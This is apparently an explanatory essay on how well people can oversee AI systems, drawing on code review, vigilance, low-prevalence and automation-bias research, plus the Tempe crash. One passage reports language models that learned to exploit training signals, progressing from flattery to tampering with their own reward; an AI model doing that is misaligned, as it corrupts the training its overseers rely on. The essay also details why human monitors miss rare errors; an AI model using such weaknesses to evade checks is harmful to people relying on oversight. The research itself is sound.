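# The load on people who oversee AI systems, and what it means for scalable oversight

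## What does a person who oversees an AI system have to do?

A person who oversees an AI system checks what it produces and does, and steps in to correct errors or misbehaviour. AI companies depend on human oversight when they train models and when they let software agents act on a user's behalf, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself, for a new feature. Two minutes later the agent returns 400 lines, which the developer has to accept or send back. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had reviewed their own work. They found that reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower caught more than half of the defects. At that pace, reviewing the 400 lines would take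 at least two hours, sixty times as long as the agent took to write them, and would still miss a good share of the defects.

Reviewers seem to miss more defects when they read faster. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes an organisation where developers who reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while peer inspections at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. The slower reading was also done by colleagues, but Kemerer and Paulk found that pace mattered even after they allowed for the developer's ability. The developer with the agent's 400 lines must also work out what each part is for, which a person reviewing their own code already knows.

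### Four oversight jobs

Some overseers only rate outputs, which are used to train a model. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and a training procedure then shifts the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. The rater has to concentrate evenly over a long run of similar items, remember the standard applied to earlier ones, and know enough to tell a correct answer from a convincing one. Mistakes spread because the model learns from them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, cites experiments in which language models that had learned to exploit inaccurate training signals progressed from flattery to tampering with their own reward. Careful ratings are also hard to buy in bulk because human labels are expensive, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes.

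A person who approves an agent's actions has to answer requests, such as to delete a folder or send a payment, before the agent continues. Each decision is short, but the person has to remember what the agent did earlier, because whether a deletion is harmless may depend on something it did ten steps before. The person also needs enough expertise to predict the action's effects. Repeated requests make people check less carefully, which is known as approval fatigue.

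Monitoring a running system is mostly waiting. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describes a person who remotely monitors a fleet of driverless vehicles. That person does other work until a vehicle escalates a problem, then has to drop that work and figure out the traffic situation from limited information. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from the same seminar by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues reach the overseer, who must then notice them and interpret them correctly. To interpret them correctly, the overseer has to know how the system normally behaves and which departures from that behaviour matter.

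An auditor examines finished work, with access to the logs and usually more time. The job depends less on memory and more on expertise, since the auditor has to reconstruct why the work was done the way it was. The auditor must also choose what to examine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many pieces of work to sample when testing whether staff understand what they have signed off. If one piece in four would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. This calculation applies to any audit by random sample, provided the auditor can recognise a failure when they see it.

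### When oversight counts as effective

Langer and colleagues define human oversight as "a human activity to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks", typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. Approval and monitoring fit this definition well. Rating happens before a model goes into use and auditing often happens afterwards, so they fit better into the layers that Gaube and colleagues add. In their scheme, real-time oversight means correcting single outputs, systemic oversight means redesigning or retraining the system based on its behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts.

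The Dagstuhl report also adopts four conditions for effectiveness from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met:

- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which intervention would help.
- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A stop button that does nothing does not supply it.
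- Self-control means that the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which includes being in a position to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

The developer has causal power, since they can reject the code with one click, and probably has fitting intentions too. Gaining epistemic access takes two hours, and self-control may depend on how many such requests came before this one.

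Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, if a monitoring job is too dull for any normal person to keep their mind on, the person doing it lacks self-control in this sense and so is not responsible for what they miss, even if the employer's job description makes them responsible. The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting.

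### Why inspection is incomplete

Even a willing and capable overseer sees only part of what an AI system does, most obviously because it produces so much. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Much agent-written code in public software projects also gets little recorded human review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from AI agents drew no review comments, against 37.9% of those from people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found that 84% had either no recorded review or a review by other agents only. These counts somewhat overstate how much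 goes unread, because a maintainer can read a change and leave no comment.

Oversight is also harder when harm can happen before anyone has time to review the decision. In the Dagstuhl driving case, the vehicle makes the time-critical decisions because the remote overseer could not make them in time. Looking inside the system is little help either. A reviewer can read ordinary software line by line, but a trained model's behaviour comes from a huge array of numbers that nobody wrote, and Gaube and colleagues conclude that explanations and transparency "do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention". The overseer therefore has to judge the system mostly by its outputs.

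An overseer may also have to check work that lies outside their knowledge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that no single expert could fully verify by having each specialist rule out wrong answers within their own field. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. That may be right for a profession as a whole, but an individual reviewer reaches that limit much sooner, because the work only has to exceed what that one person knows.

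Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Researchers have used the term for two slightly different problems. Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for making good use of limited human oversight in training, while Samuel Bowman and colleagues emphasized in 2022 the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors.

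In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI judge decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the flaws in the other's case, so that the judge can pick the right answer without being able to work it out alone. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

In recursive supervision, a person supervises an AI system with help from AI assistants that are themselves supervised. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two well-known proposals, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification, as breaking a hard evaluation into simpler parts that people can judge and recombine.

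Each scalable oversight scheme changes the human's work. According to the comparison in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a person judges competing explanations in debate, while learned evaluators take over parts of the judgement in recursive reward modelling. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

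All four jobs require a person to object to what is flawed and accept what is sound. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing them with signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence. Objecting to a flawed item is a hit, accepting a flawed item is a miss, and objecting to a sound item is a false alarm. In an invented example, three reviewers each check the same 1,100 code changes, of which 100 are flawed.

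| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Sound changes accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 100 | 900 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Ben | 50 | 50 | 17 | 983 | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| Cara | 61 | 39 | 236 | 764 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Sensitivity (d′) is a reviewer's ability to tell flawed work from sound work. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the reviewer wants before objecting, so a higher c means the reviewer objects less readily. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Ana and Ben are equally good at telling bad code from good, but Ben wants more evidence before he objects. Cara objects as readily as Ana but is much worse at telling bad code from good.

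Accuracy alone doesn't show this. Ben gets 94% of the changes right and Ana 89%, but Ben lets through half of the flawed ones. A reviewer who accepted every change unread would score 91%, higher than Ana. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that studies of AI-assisted decisions report accuracy and agreement with the AI, which doesn't show whether the tool's design has moved people's threshold.

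Whether Ben is too lenient depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for the best threshold. If only mistakes carry a cost, it reduces to this: object when the evidence is at least β times likelier to come from a flawed item than from a sound one, where

β = (sound items ÷ flawed items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If there are ten sound changes for every flawed one, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 10, which is close to Ben's threshold. He makes 67 mistakes in all, and Ana makes 120. If a miss is six times as bad as a false alarm, Ana's threshold is about right and Ben's is too lenient. In these terms, over-reliance on an AI system means using a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means using one that is too strict.

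### Attention, trust and competence

Suppose line 310 of the agent's code uses an encryption function in an unsafe way, and the developer accepts it. The cause may be a limit of attention, if the developer was tired and read the line without taking it in. It may be a limit of trust, if the agent's last fifty submissions were fine and the developer skipped to the end, relying on the agent more than the evidence on the page warranted. Or it may be a limit of competence, if the developer read the line slowly and suspiciously but did not know that this use was unsafe.

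Each case is recorded as one miss, but a lapse of attention and a lack of knowledge need very different remedies. A break restores attention, but it doesn't help a developer who lacks the necessary knowledge of cryptography. A warning that the agent has recently made mistakes may get the developer to read line 310, but that doesn't help if the developer cannot tell what is wrong with it.

Signal detection can partly separate weak competence, excessive trust and lapses of attention. Weak competence means low sensitivity even when the person is rested, as with Cara. Excessive trust tends to shift the criterion, as with Ben, but it can also lower sensitivity, because a person who skips the evidence has less information to judge by. Lapses of attention can lower sensitivity too. Counts of hits and false alarms therefore seldom identify the cause unless the conditions also change, for example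 by adding a rest, a reminder of past errors or a second reader who knows the field.

Debate and recursive supervision mainly aim to improve the overseer's competence. A second AI system that pointed to line 310 and explained the danger would give the developer knowledge they lacked. The developer would also have more text to read and would have to decide how much to trust the second system. Research on debate has mostly asked what a judge with limited computing power can verify. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that this leaves out how the framing of evidence, even truthful evidence, can sway a human judge.

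## How long can people watch for rare errors?

During the Second World War, British airmen on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They had long training and good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His experiments started the laboratory study of the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch.

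### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved around a blank white dial, one step a second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the observer had to report. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements, according to Shalev in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Some observers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

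Detections dropped by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the National Academies Press. The half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone message after an hour, urging the observer to try harder, also restored it for a time. Telling observers to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone made no difference. The observers could evidently still see the skips, since a phone call could undo much of the loss.

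Later researchers found the same early drop in many other tasks. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that detection of stationary signals declines slightly, with nearly all of the decline occurring in about the first 35 minutes. He criticized the studies because almost all left out critical conditions and few reported how well people could detect the signal before the watch began.

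Results for complicated displays are much less consistent. The National Academies Press chapter describes an experiment with three displays in which detection fell from the first signal onward. It also describes several experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources in which detection declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes the main meta-analysis, published in 1995 by Judi See and colleagues. They compared observers' sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell signals from non-signals, in the first and last periods of each watch across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. Researchers now dispute whether much of this fall was real, although it had seemed to settle that sensitivity drops as observers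 tire.

### Why detection falls

One explanation, depletion, is that watching uses up limited mental resources faster than the observer can restore them. It predicts a steeper decline on harder tasks and after lost sleep, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found both. Another explanation, underload, is that a monotonous task gives people too little to do, so they get bored and their minds wander. The paper cites evidence for this too, as people report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on and do better when the task is more varied. Making a task harder or easier therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

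The third explanation is that observers come to require more evidence before they report a signal. In many experiments they practise briefly with frequent signals, then start the real watch expecting far more signals than they get. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports this account.

Signal detection theory can separate the explanations. Depletion should lower sensitivity. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms without changing sensitivity. Mind wandering should cause lapses, in which the person misses even an obvious signal.

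Observers in these experiments make so few false alarms that growing caution can be mistaken for a drop in d′. An observer who detects 80% of signals and raises a false alarm on one non-signal in 1,000 has a d′ of 3.93. If she becomes more cautious and nothing else changes, then by the time her hits have fallen to 60%, her false alarms will have fallen to about one in 8,600. In a block of 300 non-signals she will probably make no false alarms in either state. If so, the researcher sees hits fall while false alarms stay at zero, and calculates a drop in d′ of about 0.6 even though her d′ hasn't changed.

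David Thomson and colleagues made this objection in 2016 and tested it by having participants spot words that named four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, such as the names of animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. Klein and Feltmate report that when Thomson's team compared only responses to targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter over time but sensitivity no longer fell. Klein and Feltmate accept that floors and lapses can look like a loss of sensitivity, but they think it goes too far to say that no vigilance task produces a real one.

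A newer method varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it at each strength. Lapses lower the top of the curve, a stricter criterion shifts it sideways, and lost sensitivity flattens it. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) tested 99 young adults this way and found all three changes. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) tested 356 people at a forced 40 trials a minute, a pace chosen to make a loss of sensitivity more likely. It found that people's criterion became stricter and they lapsed more often, but it found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. It also reanalysed data from an earlier study and traced the apparent sensitivity loss there to a badly specified model.

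Some recent results still conflict with this. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports that d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations during an 18-minute task without feedback and by 0.40 with it. The experimenters calculated d′ from hits and false alarms, so lapses may account for part of the fall. If occasional feedback prevents most of the decline, exhaustion is an unlikely cause.

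Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains the vigilance decrement, and they cite experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced it. On present evidence, mind-wandering and a stricter criterion for reporting an error explain more of the decrement than mental depletion does, and both are easier to remedy than depletion would be.

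### Rare targets

Rarity also causes misses in people who have just sat down and can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner varied how often a target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

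People miss rare targets partly because they rush. Those who hardly ever find anything learn to answer "nothing here" sooner, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many misses are hasty responses that people correct if given the chance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. A chance to correct an answer would help only with the hasty misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the tendency to miss rare targets as hard to mitigate.

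People are most likely to miss the rarest kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### Trained professionals

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners. Breast cancer screening in North America involves only three or four cases per 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Radiologists miss around 20 to 30% of the cancers, and Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity might explain about half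 of those misses.

Professionals seem to be less affected by time on task. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 specialists as they read the mammograms of over a million women in England. Their cancer detection rate did not change over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which for most readers meant about two hours. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th case. Since detection held steady, the lower recall rate meant fewer false alarms.

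Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked whether easier cases came later. In half of the trial, two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same trend. The most likely explanation is that readers became stricter about recalls but missed few extra cancers because they had started out recalling very freely. Among readers in Norway, who recalled less freely to begin with, false recalls fell by 19% over the first hundred cases, and the number of cancers detected fell by 5%.

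The specialists also worked under better conditions than Mackworth's observers. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, and readers choose when to take a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a smaller study of 22 baggage screeners, whose performance declined over time only when bags arrived quickly.

### One harmful action in a thousand

Even a rested and attentive overseer can raise mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions by an AI agent is harmful, and a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. For every 1,000 actions, the reviewer will flag an average of 0.8 harmful ones and about 50 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 63 is correct. A reviewer who investigates every flag will spend nearly all of that time on harmless actions, and will reasonably start to expect the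 next flag to be a false alarm.

The obvious response is to flag fewer actions. The table shows the results for 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, if the reviewer raises the criterion for flagging while sensitivity stays the same (d′ = 2.49).

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Flags that are right | Best threshold if one miss costs as much as |
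|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 80 | 20 | 1 in 63 | 370 false alarms |
| 0.5% | 500 | 46 | 54 | 1 in 12 | 36 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 100 | 27 | 73 | 1 in 5 | 10 false alarms |

At the threshold where one flag in five is right, the reviewer misses 73 out of 100 harmful actions. The last column applies the rule for the best threshold to odds of 999 to 1. By that rule, this threshold is correct if a missed harmful action is as bad as ten false alarms. If it is as bad as several hundred, which is plausible for a deleted database, the reviewer should accept about 5,000 false alarms. People who drift towards the bottom row during a long watch may be adapting sensibly to how seldom they find anything, but others bear the harm from the actions they miss.

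The reviewer would need a d′ of 3.93 to catch 80% of the harmful actions while flagging only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Changing the threshold can't raise d′. The reviewer needs better evidence or more knowledge, or has to review only actions that another check has already marked as suspicious, so that harmful ones are less rare.

### From clocks to AI systems

The arithmetic applies to any overseer, human or machine, because it depends only on the rates. The laboratory findings on attention apply to some kinds of oversight better than others. Someone who watches agents act in real time is in much the same position as the radar operators, because the chance to intervene passes whether or not they notice it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving in which drivers got worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. An auditor reading a finished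 log is more like the mammogram reader, and the English results suggest that mandatory breaks every half hour might not help the auditor much.

Laboratory signals are also very simple. Mackworth's observers knew exactly what a skip looked like and only had to notice it. Even some of the tasks that See and colleagues classed as cognitive were simple, such as picking out a zero among blurry digits. An agent's harmful command to delete a folder can look just like a harmless one, and to tell them apart the reviewer has to work out what the folder contains and what else depends on it. Nobody has measured a vigilance decrement for that kind of work nearly as precisely as in the clock experiments.

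The problem may be worse for people who review AI output. Expert radiologists can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that something in an image is abnormal, which may be why they can speed up without missing more cancers. A reviewer who speeds up on code probably skips the reasoning that would have exposed the error. AI errors also take many forms, so each kind is rarer than errors as a whole, like the items that the game players mostly missed. And because an agent usually gets things right, reviewers have a reason to check less besides boredom or fatigue.

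Feedback may be the largest difference. When a woman in the English programme develops symptoms of a cancer that screening missed, the national cancer registry reports the cancer to the screening centre. A reviewer who accepts a silent defect, an error that triggers no visible failure, may never find out. Unless someone plants known errors among the real work, that reviewer can gradually become more lenient and notice only that there are fewer false alarms.

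## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

If an agent's last fifty code changes were sound, the developer has good reason to expect the next one to be sound too. The developer then reads it less carefully and is more likely to miss the first bad change. Researchers studying cockpit automation described this behaviour decades before coding agents existed, and they distinguish two forms of it.

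Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less because it has been reliable. A complacent developer skips the part of the file that contains the unsafe encryption. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. A developer with this bias may read the unsafe code closely but accept it because the agent's summary describes the encryption as standard.

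Either habit can lead to errors of omission or commission. Suppose the developer runs an automated security scanner over the agent's code. The developer makes an error of omission if the scanner misses the unsafe line and, seeing no warning, the developer misses it too. Rewriting a sound line because the scanner flagged it is an error of commission. Complacency mostly leads to omissions, because a person who isn't watching can respond only to what the system reports, while automation bias leads to both.

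### Busy people in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

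After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

This problem differs from the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers missed signals even though they had nothing else to do. The people in the simulator could see the failures well enough, but they had other work to do and a machine that seemed to be handling the monitoring. A developer who answers email while an agent runs is in much the same position.

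An earlier experiment by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found no such effect. Participants monitored simulated air traffic with a computer aid that pointed out possible conflicts between aircraft but occasionally missed one. They detected the missed conflicts about as efficiently as people who had no aid. They may have had attention to spare, since their task was to monitor.

### What experts and training change

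*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias can also affect teams, so a second reviewer who sees the same recommendation may help less than one would hope.

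Parasuraman and Manzey also argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, because attention is central to both. A person who follows a wrong recommendation may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked without taking it in. If so, the developer who skips line 310 and the developer who reads it but trusts the summary differ less than the definitions suggest.

They conclude that expertise doesn't eliminate the problem, though it may reduce it. Later work on radiologists gives an idea of how much remains.

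### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

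| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the system's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the cases wrong. These five very experienced radiologists had worked for over 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, which is an error of commission.

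The experiment probably overstates how much harm wrong suggestions do. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so the gap includes the help people got from right suggestions. If a radiologist would have got 65% of the cases right alone, a wrong suggestion would lower that by about 45 percentage points, not 60. The study also had only five very experienced readers. On the other hand, the system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, which gave the radiologists plenty of chances to notice that it was unreliable.

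Another mammography experiment tested errors of omission. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This supports the view that attention is part of automation bias, since the AI's suggestion affected where people looked as well as what they concluded.

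Smaller effects appear elsewhere in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts followed advice that moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

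The 38 harmful reversals are 7% of all assessments, but that figure can't be compared directly with the drop among the radiologists, because the total includes cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Measuring how easily an AI system misleads people requires counting only the cases in which it was wrong.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to explaining such errors as complacency. They argue that the errors may often come from complex ways of deciding under uncertainty, and that how people use a computer's help depends on the case, their skills and the design of the tool. A radiologist who is working carefully but hesitates between two neighbouring categories may treat the computer's suggestion as a colleague's opinion, follow it, and end up with the wrong answer.

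### Analysts with an AI agent

Unlike the mammography system, language models can argue for their recommendations. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts defer to an agent that does this. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse a data set and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the participants were professional analysts and worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

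Each participant made four decisions about the analysis and then made the final recommendation. Every decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The participants didn't know that anyone had assigned the agent a preference.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% by chance. Those who had already taken a side often switched, and the agent's preference changed the rate of switching by 53 percentage points. Its preference about the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 points, which could have been due to chance. But the earlier decisions feed into the final one, and in an exploratory analysis the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing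 the more common one.

Afterwards, the participants could mostly recall their decisions correctly, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An auditor reading those justifications would have had little chance of tracing the reasoning to the agent.

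Because neither option was wrong, this experiment measured deference and can't show that the analysts missed errors. Some may have found the argument convincing, and others may have seen no reason to resist. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on over-reliance usually assumes a correct answer to judge people's trust against. Without one, it is harder to say how much deference is too much. But if an agent did make a bad argument for a bad option, these results give little reason to expect that experts would notice how much it had influenced them.

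### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A paid operator sat in the car to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this kind of task, left to people when the rest is automated, among the "ironies of automation".

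According to the NTSB, the operator began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the impact, with the car moving at 39 miles an hour. The car travelled about 35 centimetres in that time. The board determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her visually throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. Bus & Motorcoach News' *plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the board's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

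The phone had distracted her from the start, and her attention didn't fade during the trip. It is therefore probably a coincidence that she had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB, which is close to the 20 minutes after which complacency appeared in the flight simulator. The case shows that paying someone to watch a system doesn't ensure that they watch it, but it doesn't show how often operators in her position looked away without any harm.

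### When it makes sense not to check

Checking takes time, and someone who checked everything would lose much of the benefit of having an automated system. Reduced checking can therefore be a rational response to a reliable system. On this view, a person should check a piece of work only if

p × d × L > C,

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that a check would catch it, L is the loss if the error gets through, and C is the cost of the check.

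Suppose the developer needs two hours to review the agent's 400 lines, and the developer's time costs $100 an hour. A review catches 60% of errors, and each missed error costs $5,000.

| Chance of an error | Expected saving from a review | Cost of the review | Worth reviewing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $600 | $200 | Yes |
| 10% | $300 | $200 | Yes |
| 5% | $150 | $200 | No |
| 1% | $30 | $200 | No |

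The break-even point is an error rate of 6.7%, so if the agent improves from one error in ten changes to one in twenty, the developer should go from reviewing every change to reviewing none. This might look like complacency to someone who saw only the change in the developer's behaviour.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is. A developer with calibrated trust would check often when the agent is likely to be wrong and seldom when it is likely to be right. Experiments show people checking less after a run of good results, but their trust may still be calibrated. Judging that requires knowing how much checking would have been best, given the error rate and the other demands on people's time. In the flight simulator, for example, checking the gauges left people less time for the tracking and fuel tasks.

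Some medical evidence supports the rational view. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 32 observations, the pathologists became less accurate after seeing its prediction, and only 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Their accuracy improved more often than it fell. Language models seem to have a similarly mixed effect on doctors, judging by the title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

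Even strong automation bias does little damage on average if errors are rare. The inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the system's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. If the system were wrong in only 2% of cases, they would be right in 78.5% of all cases, about one percentage point less than with a perfect system. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, they would be right in about 62%.

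But the rational view explains skipped checks better than it explains bad judgement during a check. The radiologists had to rate every mammogram, so they had already spent the time, and most still gave the wrong answer when the suggestion was wrong. The flight simulator results don't fit the rational view well either. People with a routine of constant reliability did worse than people with one whose reliability changed. Some in the constant group had a routine that consistently missed many malfunctions, and they should have watched closely if they were weighing the effort of checking against its benefit.

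### Where the calculation breaks down

To apply the rule, the overseer has to know the agent's error rate, and usually doesn't. Suppose the developer has reviewed fifty changes in full and found nothing wrong. If each review catches an error only 60% of the time, an agent that makes errors in 9.7% of its changes would still produce such a clean record one time in twenty. That rate is well above the break-even point of 6.7%. To rule out 6.7% with 95% confidence, the developer would need 74 clean reviews, or about 148 hours of reading.

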